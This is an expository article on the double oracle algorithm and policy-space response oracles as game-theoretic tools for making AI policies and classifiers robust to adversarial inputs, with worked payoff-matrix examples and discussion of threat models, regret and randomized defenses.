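# The double oracle algorithm as a way to find AI policies that withstand adversarial inputs

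## Background: zero-sum games, mixed strategies and trained policies

The double oracle algorithm solves two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have too many options to list. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it to plan a robot's route past sensors that an adversary had hidden. The robot could not detect the sensors, so it could not react to them, and the adversary could counter any single route by placing sensors along it. The robot's best plan was therefore to choose at random among several routes, and the adversary's was to choose at random among several sensor placements.

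The same mathematics applies to an AI system whose inputs an adversary can influence. The AI system is the defender, and the attacker is whoever chooses or disturbs its inputs to lower the defender's payoff. The algorithm returns a probability distribution over policies and a lower bound on the defender's average payoff that holds whatever the attacker does. This bound is mathematically proven when every calculation is exact, but it has weaker support when trained neural networks replace the exact calculations.

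### Policies, payoffs and adversarial inputs

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its actions. A chess program has one, and so does a thermostat. To compare policies, researchers attach a number called a reward to each step and add the rewards up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal as choosing the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

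where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there, and $R$ is the reward.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen to make a system perform badly. The attacker may alter observations, for instance by shifting the pixels of a camera image too slightly for a person to notice. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a search for the altered input $x'$ that changes a network's output the most while staying within a budget $\epsilon$ of the true input $x$, so that $\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$. The attacker may also alter actions, so that a robot turns twelve degrees when its policy chose ten. An attack on a language model is a hostile text prompt. In a board game, the attacker does not need to tamper with anything, because legal but unusual moves can lead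 the agent into positions that its training never covered.

In all these cases the attacker also follows a policy. Fix a defender policy $i$ and an attacker policy $j$, let the episode run, and the expected total reward is the payoff $A_{ij}$. The defender wants it high and the attacker wants it low. The game is zero-sum because the two payoffs cancel:

$$u_{\text{defender}}(i,j) = A_{ij}, \qquad u_{\text{attacker}}(i,j) = -A_{ij}.$$

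Each player picks a whole policy before the episode starts, so a policy that goes on to take a thousand actions still counts as a single move in this game. Game theorists call such a move a pure strategy. The full table of payoffs, with one row per defender policy and one column per attacker policy, is the matrix $A$. (McMahan and colleagues count costs where this matrix has payoffs, which swaps every maximum and minimum.)

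### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose the defender has two detectors but can run only one at a time. The attacker knows two attacks. Each detector stops a different attack and misses the other, and the defender scores 1 for stopping an attack and 0 for missing it.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detector 2 | 0 | 1 |

A defender who always runs detector 1 has a worst case of 0, because the attacker will use attack 2. Always running detector 2 also gives a worst case of 0. But if the defender tosses a fair coin before each attack to choose the detector, each attack fails half the time, even if the attacker alternates between the two. This raises the worst case from 0 to 1/2 without adding a detector.

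The coin is a mixed strategy, or mixture: a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one. Write $x_i$ for the probability that the defender draws policy $i$ and $y_j$ for the probability that the attacker draws policy $j$. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, and the expected payoff is

$$x^\top A y = \sum_i \sum_j x_i \, A_{ij} \, y_j.$$

In the standard setting, the attacker may know the defender's probabilities but not which policy was drawn (von Stengel, 2022, *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*). An attacker who steals the defender's source code and learns that the coin is fair gains nothing. But an attacker who can see how the coin lands, or try both attacks against the same toss, wins every time.

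Real classifiers can behave like the two detectors. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line and an attacker who may move each point by at most 1. Each of two classifiers misclassifies a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack. Choosing between the two with a fair coin lowers the error rate under attack to 3/4. For the half of the points in the middle, the attacker has to guess which way to push, so the attack works only half the time. The coin doesn't help with the other half, because the same move fools both classifiers. Randomising helps to the extent that the policies in the mixture fail on different attacks. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) builds a mixture by starting from one classifier, taking the optimal attack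 on it, and adding a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack.

### Best responses, equilibrium and the minimax theorem

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent mixture. Against the attacker's mixture $y$, the defender's best response is a row that attains

$$\max_i \, (Ay)_i .$$

Some single row is always a best response to the opponent's mixed strategy $y$. The payoff of any mixture of rows against $y$ is a weighted average of those rows' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A player may need to randomize over policies to be safe, but can answer a known mixed strategy with one policy.

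A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$x^\top A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y \qquad \text{for all mixtures } x \text{ and } y.$$

In the detector example, the attacker and the defender each choose either of their two options with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. If the attacker used attack 1 more often than attack 2, the defender would always use detector 1, and the attacker would do worse than at equilibrium.

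Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the theorem that makes this a useful notion of safety. For any finite zero-sum game there is a single number $v$, the game value, with

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; v \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y .$$

On the left side, the defender commits to a mixture first, and the attacker replies knowing it. On the right side, the attacker commits first and the defender replies. Replying can never be worse than committing, so the left side is at most the right side. More surprisingly, replying is no better either when both players may randomise, so the two sides are equal. In the detector game, the left side would be 0 and the right side 1 if the players had to choose pure strategies, but both are 1/2 with mixtures.

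The other half of the equality has a short proof if we assume Nash's later result that an equilibrium exists. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, starts from an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ with payoff $v$. The defender cannot gain by deviating, so every row gives the defender at most $v$ against $y^*$, and the right side of the theorem is at most $v$. The attacker cannot gain either, so every column gives the defender at least $v$ against $x^*$, and the left side is at least $v$. Together with the easy half, this proves that the two sides are equal.

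The game value is the payoff the defender can guarantee with its best mixture. A game can have many equilibria, but Daskalakis, Cai and Panigrahi (2010), in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, show that in a zero-sum game they all have the same payoff, and that any equilibrium mixture of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium mixture of the other. The defender therefore does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing. Neither property holds in general for games that are not zero-sum.

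Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many policies. A game with infinitely many policies may have no value, so one has to check that it does. Meunier and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, the game between a randomised classifier and an attacker has the same value whichever side moves first.

### Solving a small game by linear programming

A linear program is a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves one of moderate size quickly. The defender's problem has exactly this form:

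$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & v \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every attacker policy } j, \\
& \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i .
\end{aligned}
$$

This program finds the mixture with the largest $v$ such that its payoff against every single attacker policy is at least $v$. The attacker's mixtures need no constraints, again because an average cannot fall below the smallest number in it. For the two detectors, the constraints are $x_1 \ge v$, $x_2 \ge v$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and maximizing $v$ gives $x_1 = x_2 = v = 1/2$. The attacker's program is the dual of the defender's, and solvers usually return both solutions at once.

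The optimal mixed strategy is rarely an even split. Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with payoffs 3 and −1 in the first row and −2 and 1 in the second. The row player chooses probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$ to maximize the guaranteed expected payoff $v$, subject to $3x_1 - 2x_2 \ge v$ and $-x_1 + x_2 \ge v$. The solution is to play the rows with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7, and the value of the game is 1/7. The first row gets less than half the weight even though it contains the largest payoff.

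The linear program needs one variable per defender policy and one constraint per attacker policy. The coarsest map in McMahan and colleagues' robot experiments had 54 by 45 cells, with 16 possible directions of movement in each. If every cell were open floor, there would be $16^{2430}$ rules assigning one direction to each cell, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A payoff matrix covering that many policies is too large to write down or give to a solver.

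### Exploitability and the gap

Most mixtures that come up in practice are not equilibria, so it helps to measure how far off they are. The exploitability of a defender mixture $x$ is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the game value:

$$e(x) = v - \min_{y} x^\top A y .$$

Always running detector 1 has an exploitability of 1/2. Flipping a coin that picks detector 1 with probability 0.6 has a worst case of 0.4 and an exploitability of 0.1. Game researchers use exploitability to evaluate learning algorithms. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) did this across more than 7,000 training runs.

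The formula contains $v$, which in a large game is the very thing nobody knows. The gap avoids it. For a pair of mixtures $(x, y)$, the gap is the defender's best payoff against $y$ minus the worst-case payoff of $x$:

$$g(x,y) = \max_{x'} x'^\top A y \;-\; \min_{y'} x^\top A y' .$$

The first term is never below $v$ and the second is never above it. If the defender uses the 0.6 coin and the attacker picks attack 1 with probability 0.7, the first term is 0.7, the second is 0.4, and the gap is 0.3. Of that, 0.1 is the defender's shortfall and 0.2 is the attacker's. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium, and it is always at least as large as the defender's exploitability. A small gap therefore guarantees that the defender's exploitability is small, and computing the gap requires only two best responses.

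### What deep reinforcement learning supplies

Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds an exact best response for the robot on its map. No such algorithm is available for an agent that drives a car or writes text, so researchers usually use deep reinforcement learning instead. The policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer runs the policy many times, records which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted network. To train a response to a fixed mixture of opponents, the computer draws an opponent from the mixture at the start of each episode and otherwise trains the policy in the same way.

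Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the common way to make the adjustments. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it around a known failure: a single large adjustment can wreck a policy that was working. Let $r_t$ be the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let $\hat{A}_t$, the advantage, be an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. PPO maximises the average of

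$$\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $r_t$ off at the ends of the interval. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further credit for making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier than it was in the last round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, the latter dragged below zero by a collapse on one task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO as the default for large-scale applications. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts its popularity down to simplicity, stability and flexibility, and grants that other methods are more elegant and sometimes need less data.

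None of this shows that the resulting policy is the best one. PPO improves a policy in small steps, so it may stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a better policy exists elsewhere. Most convergence theorems don't rule this out. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, prove that an idealised PPO reaches points where the gradient is nearly zero, which is true of any local optimum. They note that proofs of reaching the best policy rely on strong assumptions, such as a policy stored as a table with separate entries for every situation instead of a network. Su, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, extend the analysis to more of what practitioners run, but state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO".

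When the defender's reply falls short of the best, the defender misses a possible improvement. When the attacker's reply falls short, the problem is more awkward, because a training run that fails to find an attack looks just like one where no attack exists. If the replies are good but not the best, the gap computed from them is too small, so the certificate is weaker than it appears.

The double oracle algorithm starts with a few policies for each player and uses linear programming to solve the game limited to those policies, called the restricted game. The solution gives each player a mixture of policies. An oracle, which is any procedure that returns a best response, then finds each player's best response to the other's mixture. The algorithm adds both responses to the restricted game and solves it again, stopping when neither response does better than the policies already there. Policy-space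 response oracles (PSRO) is the same algorithm with deep reinforcement learning as the oracle.

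## Stating the robustness problem as a zero-sum game

The double oracle algorithm takes a game as its input, so somebody must first specify which attacks are possible, what the payoff measures, what the attacker knows, and how the defender will use the resulting mixture. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the game as specified. If the game leaves out an attack that a real attacker can make, even an exact solution guarantees nothing against that attack.

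### Which attacks the attacker may use

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For robots and other agents trained by reinforcement learning, the usual limit is a budget $\epsilon$ that applies separately at each step. Let $s_t$ be the true situation and $\tilde{s}_t$ what the agent observes, and let $a_t$ be the action the agent chooses and $\tilde{a}_t$ the one it carries out. The attacker must then satisfy

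$$\|\tilde{s}_t - s_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\tilde{a}_t - a_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{at every step } t,$$

depending on whether it attacks observations or actions. An attack on observations deceives the agent but leaves the world as it was. An attack on actions lets the agent see correctly and changes what it does. Schott and colleagues also cover attacks on the environment's dynamics, which would include changing the friction of a floor.

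Adding attacks to the attacker's set can lower the game value but never raise it, because the defender's worst case is then a minimum over more policies. Widening the threat model therefore extends the guarantee to more attacks but may weaken it.

A budget that applies to each step separately allows some unrealistic attacks. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. Preparing for such a wind may make a policy too cautious. They therefore add a second limit, on how fast the perturbation may change. Write $p_t$ for the perturbation at step $t$, which is $\tilde{s}_t - s_t$ or $\tilde{a}_t - a_t$. A temporally coupled attacker must satisfy both

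$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

In most of their experiments, $\bar{\epsilon}$ is a fifth of $\epsilon$, so moving a perturbation from one extreme to the opposite one, a distance of $2\epsilon$, takes ten steps instead of the one an uncoupled attacker needs. Two perturbations within the budget differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so setting $\bar{\epsilon}$ to $2\epsilon$ or more removes the second limit and restores the ordinary threat model.

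The coupled attacker has fewer options, so the best coupled attack cannot do more harm than the best uncoupled one. But Liang and colleagues argue that the limit can make a *trained* attacker stronger. A steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and an attacker learns to push steadily more easily when it has fewer possibilities to search. In their experiments, a policy that kept its balance under standard attacks tended to fall to one side under coupled ones, even though the standard threat model already allowed those coupled attacks. So training under a wide threat model doesn't protect the defender from every attack the model allows if the attackers used in training never find the worst ones.

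A perturbation can take any value within its budget, so the attacker has infinitely many policies and von Neumann's theorem does not apply. Liang and colleagues prove convergence for episodes of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions, but their simulated robots have continuous actions. Rounding perturbations to a grid makes the attacker's options finite, but the guarantee then covers only perturbations on the grid.

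### Reward or regret as the payoff

The obvious payoff is the defender's total reward. It can make the defender overcautious when some conditions are bad for every policy. Suppose a delivery drone can fly a fast route or a careful one, in calm weather or in a storm, and earns these rewards:

| | Calm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 1 |

The drone earns less in a storm whatever it does, so an opponent who wants to lower its reward always picks the storm. The drone's best reply is to fly the careful route every time. This guarantees a reward of 1 but gives up 8 points on every calm day to gain 1 point on a stormy one.

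Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the conditions that occurred. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, use it to plan ranger patrols against poachers. The rangers' uncertainty is about how poachers behave, for example how strongly past patrols deter them. A fictional opponent called nature picks the parameters $z$ of that behaviour from a known range. If $r(\pi, z)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under $z$, and $\pi^*(z)$ is the best policy for $z$, then

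$$\text{regret}(\pi, z) = r(\pi^*(z), z) - r(\pi, z).$$

The defender's payoff is minus the regret and nature's payoff is the regret, so the game is still zero-sum. For the drone, the fast route has a regret of 0 in calm weather and 1 in a storm, and the careful route has a regret of 8 in calm weather and 0 in a storm. The mixture with the smallest worst-case expected regret takes the fast route with probability 8/9, which makes the expected regret 8/9 in either weather. The expected reward of this mixture is about 9.1 in calm weather and 0.1 in a storm.

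If nobody controls the weather, giving up 0.9 in a storm to gain 7.1 in calm weather looks like a good trade. But if an attacker can cause storms at will, the defender will only ever see storms, and the careful route is right. Regret therefore suits uncertainty about conditions better than it suits an opponent who is trying to minimise the defender's reward. The choice between regret and reward makes no difference when the best achievable reward is the same in every condition, because regret is then a constant minus reward.

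Regret also makes the attacker's computation harder, because the attacker has to find both the most damaging conditions and the best policy for them. Xu and colleagues therefore train a procedure that returns the two together. If the training finds a policy worse than the true best one, the computed regret is too small. The defender's best response to a fixed mixture of conditions stays the same, because subtracting the best reward for each condition changes every entry in that condition's column by the same amount.

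Worst-case regret can itself be too conservative, since it ignores how likely each condition is. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study capture-the-flag games in which one team searches for a flag and the other team knows where it is. Suppose the searchers think that three locations have probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 per cent. If they plan for exactly these probabilities, opponents can exploit the plan by shifting them, perhaps to 0, 5 and 95 per cent. If the searchers instead plan for the worst location, they may put all their effort into one that is difficult to search and rarely used. As a compromise, Aggarwal and How assume that rare locations stay rare, let the probabilities of the common ones shift in any way, and minimise the worst-case regret over the remaining possibilities. Their guarantee fails if an opponent makes a rare location common.

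### What the attacker knows

The equilibrium guarantee allows the attacker to know the mixture but not the draw. If the attacker sees the draw, it can choose the worst attack for each policy separately, and the defender's expected payoff falls to

$$\sum_i x_i \min_j A_{ij} \;\le\; \max_i \min_j A_{ij}.$$

The right side is the worst case of the best single policy, so mixing no longer helps. In the game with two detectors and two attacks, the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 0. It falls less if the attacker has only partial information about the coin. An attacker who guesses the coin correctly 80 per cent of the time, perhaps from the system's response time, gets through 80 per cent of the time.

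An attacker may also watch the defender during an episode and work out which policy was drawn. The guarantee covers this only if the attacker's set includes policies that watch and adapt, because their payoffs already reflect whatever they learn. If the designer modelled the attacker as picking one fixed perturbation in advance, the guarantee does not hold against an attacker that reacts.

The defender's information matters too. McMahan and colleagues assume the robot cannot detect the hidden sensors, because planning without observations takes polynomial time, while planning with them is known to be hard. If the robot could detect the sensors, their algorithm would still return a plan, but it might be worse than necessary, because none of the robot's policies includes checking whether a path is being watched before taking it.

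### When randomising helps a classifier

Meunier and colleagues show that randomising does not reduce the lowest achievable error when there is no attacker. If there is an attacker, whether randomising helps depends on the classifiers in the mixture and on what the defender could have used instead.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* argues for randomizing between classifiers in a game where the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it changes, or for the distance it moves inputs. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason not to move every point towards the boundary between the classes, even when this achieves nothing, which can produce a trivial equilibrium with no randomness. With a penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, and for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better in the worst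 case. In a small illustrated example, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier, and 7 succeed after adversarial training, which retrains it on attacked inputs. Choosing with equal probability between the original classifier and a best reply to the attack lowers the average to 6.5.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the same work measured 55 per cent accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks and 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained one. These results overstated the mixture's advantage, as its accuracy dropped considerably when later researchers designed attacks specifically for mixtures. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes one way this can happen: an attack algorithm may fail to find a perturbation that fools some of the classifiers even though one exists, which makes the mixture look safer than it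 is. Meunier and colleagues reported a gain of a little more than 1 per cent over adversarial training on the same photographs. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture beats its best member. For a given input, take the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, using a different perturbation for each. Then take the largest total probability that the attacker can fool with a single perturbation. The difference is what they call the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. They prove that

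$$\text{error of the mixture} \;=\; \text{average error of its members} \;-\; \text{average matching penny gap},$$

where all errors are under attack. A mixture therefore beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. If all members are equally robust, mixing them can only help or make no difference, a result that also appears in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

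Mixing classifiers can lower the error under attack by anywhere from 0 to 1. If the classifiers' boundaries run parallel to each other, the same perturbation fools any two that the attacker can fool individually, and mixing doesn't help. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an infinite family of classifiers in which the attacker can fool each one, but no perturbation fools two of them. A mixture spread over the whole family has an error of 0 under attack, although each classifier alone has an error of 1.

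A mixture may have lower error under attack than each of its members but higher error than a classifier outside it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for problems with two labels, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mixture gives input $x$ the positive label. Each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" whenever $h(x)$ is above $\alpha$. The mixture's error under attack is at least the average of these classifiers' errors under attack over $\alpha$, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture.

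The example from Meunier and colleagues with points on a line shows how large the difference can be. Half of the points sit at 0 and have the negative label, and the rest sit at −1 and 1 and have the positive label. Choosing between two classifiers with a fair coin gives an error of 3/4 under attack. Any threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that makes no errors without an attack but fails on every point under attack. Any threshold from 1/2 upwards gives a classifier that always answers "negative", which is wrong on half of the points whatever the attacker does and so has a lower error under attack than the coin. The average of the two classifiers' errors under attack, 1 and 1/2, is 3/4, as the theorem requires.

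Mixtures can still be useful, because this result holds only for two labels. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several cases with many labels where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error, and identify three conditions the data must meet for randomising to help. The theorem also assumes that the defender can run every classifier in the mixture and combine the answers, which is impossible for a defender who can run only one of two detectors at a time. Finally, the theorem concerns single answers to single inputs, so it doesn't settle whether mixtures help agents that act over many steps.

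### Attackers who try again

The game value is an average over draws, which may be the wrong quantity if the attacker needs to succeed only once. When the defender chooses between the two detectors by tossing a fair coin, each attack fails with probability 1/2. If the defender tosses the coin again for each attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability $1 - 1/1024$, or about 99.9 per cent.

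If a randomised classifier labels an attacked input correctly with probability $p$, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, so repeated attempts make a mistake more likely. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same input again. They compared randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a version that uses the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one in every setting, including the 100 noisy copies per vote that the original defence used.

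Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the randomness helped against a single attack by someone with full knowledge of the classifier. Fixing the noise made almost no difference for randomised smoothing with five or more copies, or for a second defence. The third defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating network. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with random noise and 67 per cent with fixed noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise removal. That is fair, but 21 points is a substantial loss, and alternating between just two noise patterns recovered 16 of them.

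Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply that they are measuring long-run average accuracy instead. Which measure is right depends on the application. Average accuracy suits a spam filter, which is still useful if it stops half of the spam, but not a lock, which is useless if an intruder can open it on every second try.

Fixing the randomness works against an attacker who keeps sending the same input, the case Lucas and colleagues analyse, but it is not a general remedy either. An attacker who tries both attacks is certain to get through if the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the same detector, but would have only a 3/4 chance if the defender tossed it afresh each time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a better option for classifiers that add noise to their inputs, which is to build one deterministic classifier from several noise draws chosen in advance. With enough draws,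 its error under attack is very likely to be close to that of the randomised original. As with the threshold classifiers, the defender must be able to run all the versions on each input.

The cleanest solution is to build the repetition into the game, so that one play consists of ten attempts and the defender scores 1 only for stopping all ten. With two detectors and two attacks, the value of this game is 1/1024, because if the attacker chooses each attack by a fair coin flip, no sequence of detectors matches all ten attacks more often than that. No mixture of detectors can do better, so the defender has to change the game, for instance by locking an account after two failed attempts.

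### One draw per episode or new randomness at every step

The simplest way to use a mixture is to draw one policy at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities of all the policies in the mixture at every step gives a different policy, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

Suppose a robot follows either policy 1 or policy 2 in each episode, with equal probability. Policy 1 always goes through a certain junction and turns left there. Policy 2 takes another route, but in one episode out of ten a door on that route is locked, so it goes to the junction and turns right. Under this mixture, the robot turns left at the junction in 50 per cent of episodes and right in 5 per cent. If the robot instead averages the two policies at each step, it still reaches the junction in 55 per cent of episodes, but it turns right half of those times, or in 27.5 per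 cent of all episodes. It would therefore pass a sensor in the right-hand corridor more than five times as often as under the mixture.

The correct conversion weights each policy by how often it reaches the situation. McMahan and colleagues describe a policy by its visitation frequencies: $f_i(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per episode that policy $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The frequencies of the mixture are the weighted average of these, and dividing by the total for each situation gives the action probabilities:

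$$f(s,a) = \sum_i x_i f_i(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{f(s,a)}{\sum_b f(s,b)}.$$

At the junction, the frequency is 0.5 for left and 0.05 for right, so the single policy should turn left with probability 10/11. In the robot problem, a policy's expected cost is the sum of its visitation frequencies, each multiplied by the cost the adversary has set for it. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same expected cost for every sensor placement, so the guarantee also holds for the single policy.

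The adversary's side does not need this weighting. McMahan and colleagues point out that drawing one set of costs at the start has the same expected result as drawing a new set from the same distribution at every step. In their example, a guard has several cameras but only one monitor, and can switch between the cameras at random throughout the episode. The expected result is the same because the choice of camera does not affect where the intruder goes.

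The conversion by visitation frequencies relies on the same fact. If the attacker disturbs observations or actions, it also affects which situations the defender reaches, so the frequencies differ from one attacker policy to the next and no single set of action probabilities matches the mixture against all of them. A defender with a memory can still do the conversion. At each step, it weights policy $i$ by

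$$x_i \prod_{\tau < t} \pi_i(a_\tau \mid h_\tau),$$

where $h_\tau$ is everything the defender had observed and done before choosing action $a_\tau$. This is the original probability of the policy multiplied by the probability that it would have chosen the actions taken so far. The attacker's behaviour affects all the policies' weights by the same factor, which cancels when the defender rescales them to sum to one. The result matches the mixture against every attacker, but the defender has to evaluate every policy at every step, whereas drawing one policy at the start means running only that one.

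## Running the exact algorithm and checking its answer

Once the game is specified, the algorithm needs an exact oracle for each player and a way to solve small games, which linear programming provides. The oracles search every policy in the game, including those outside the restricted game. The algorithm can therefore prove a bound for the whole game while writing down only a small part of its payoff matrix.

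### The steps and the two bounds

McMahan and colleagues start from one arbitrary policy for each player. Let $D$ be the set of defender policies found so far and $K$ the set of attacker policies found so far. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which the defender may mix only over $D$ and the attacker only over $K$. The solution is a pair of mixtures $x$ and $y$, with value $w$.
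2. Ask the defender's oracle for a best response to $y$ among all defender policies. It earns $u = \max_i (Ay)_i$.
3. Ask the attacker's oracle for a best response to $x$ among all attacker policies. It holds the defender to $\ell = \min_j (x^\top A)_j$.
4. If $u - \ell$ is zero, or below a tolerance chosen in advance, stop and return $x$ and $y$. Otherwise add the two responses to $D$ and $K$ and begin the next round.

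The two responses bound the game value from both sides:

$$\ell \;\le\; v \;\le\; u .$$

Their difference, $u - \ell$, is the gap, so the algorithm computes the gap in every round anyway.

The lower bound $\ell$ matters most to a defender who wants a guarantee, because it is the worst-case payoff of the mixture $x$ against every attacker policy in the game. The upper bound $u$ limits how much a better mixture could add. The restricted value $w$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$ but is not a bound on $v$, because it can be too low if a defender policy is missing or too high if an attacker policy is missing.

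### A game with four policies on each side

Suppose the defender has policies d1 to d4, the attacker has attacks a1 to a4, and the defender's payoffs are these:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| d2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| d3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d4 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with d1 and a1. The only entry in this restricted game is 0, so its value is 0. Against a1, the defender's best response is d2, which earns 1. Against d1, the attacker's best response is a2, which gives the defender −1. The value of the full game therefore lies between −1 and 1, a gap of 2.

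The second restricted game has policies d1 and d2 and attacks a1 and a2. d2 does better than d1 against both attacks, and a2 does better than a1 against both policies, so the solution is d2 against a2, again with value 0. The defender's best response to a2 is d3, which earns 1, and the attacker's best response to d2 is a3, which gives the defender −1, so the gap is still 2.

The third restricted game has three policies on each side. If the defender plays d1, d2 and d3 with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$, its payoffs against a1, a2 and a3 are

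$$q - 2r, \qquad r - p, \qquad 2p - q .$$

All three are zero when $p = r$ and $q = 2p$, which gives the mixture (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The same calculation gives the attacker these probabilities on a1, a2 and a3. The oracles then check the full game. Against the attacker's mixture, d1, d2 and d3 each earn 0 and d4 earns −2.5. Against the defender's mixture, a1, a2 and a3 each give 0 and a4 gives 1. Neither player can do better than 0, so the gap is 0 and the algorithm stops.

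| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | a1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | d2, a2 |
| 2 | d2 | a2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | d3, a3 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The policies d4 and a4 never enter the restricted game. The defender does worse with d4 than with d1 against every attack, so d4 is never a best response. An attacker who plays a1 or a2 with equal probability does better than with a4 against every defender policy, so a4 is never a best response either.

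The restricted value was 0, the true game value, from the first round on. But the mixture was wrong twice, because d1 and d2 each have a worst case of −1. This error can be detected only from the oracles' responses.

### The gap can rise

The gap did not fall between the first two rounds, and in some games it rises. If the payoff of d2 against a3 is changed from −1 to −2, and that of d3 against a2 from 1 to 2, the algorithm finds the same policies in the same order, but the gap is 2, then 4, then 0, and the final mixture is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with three strategies per player in which the gap also rises from 2 to 4.

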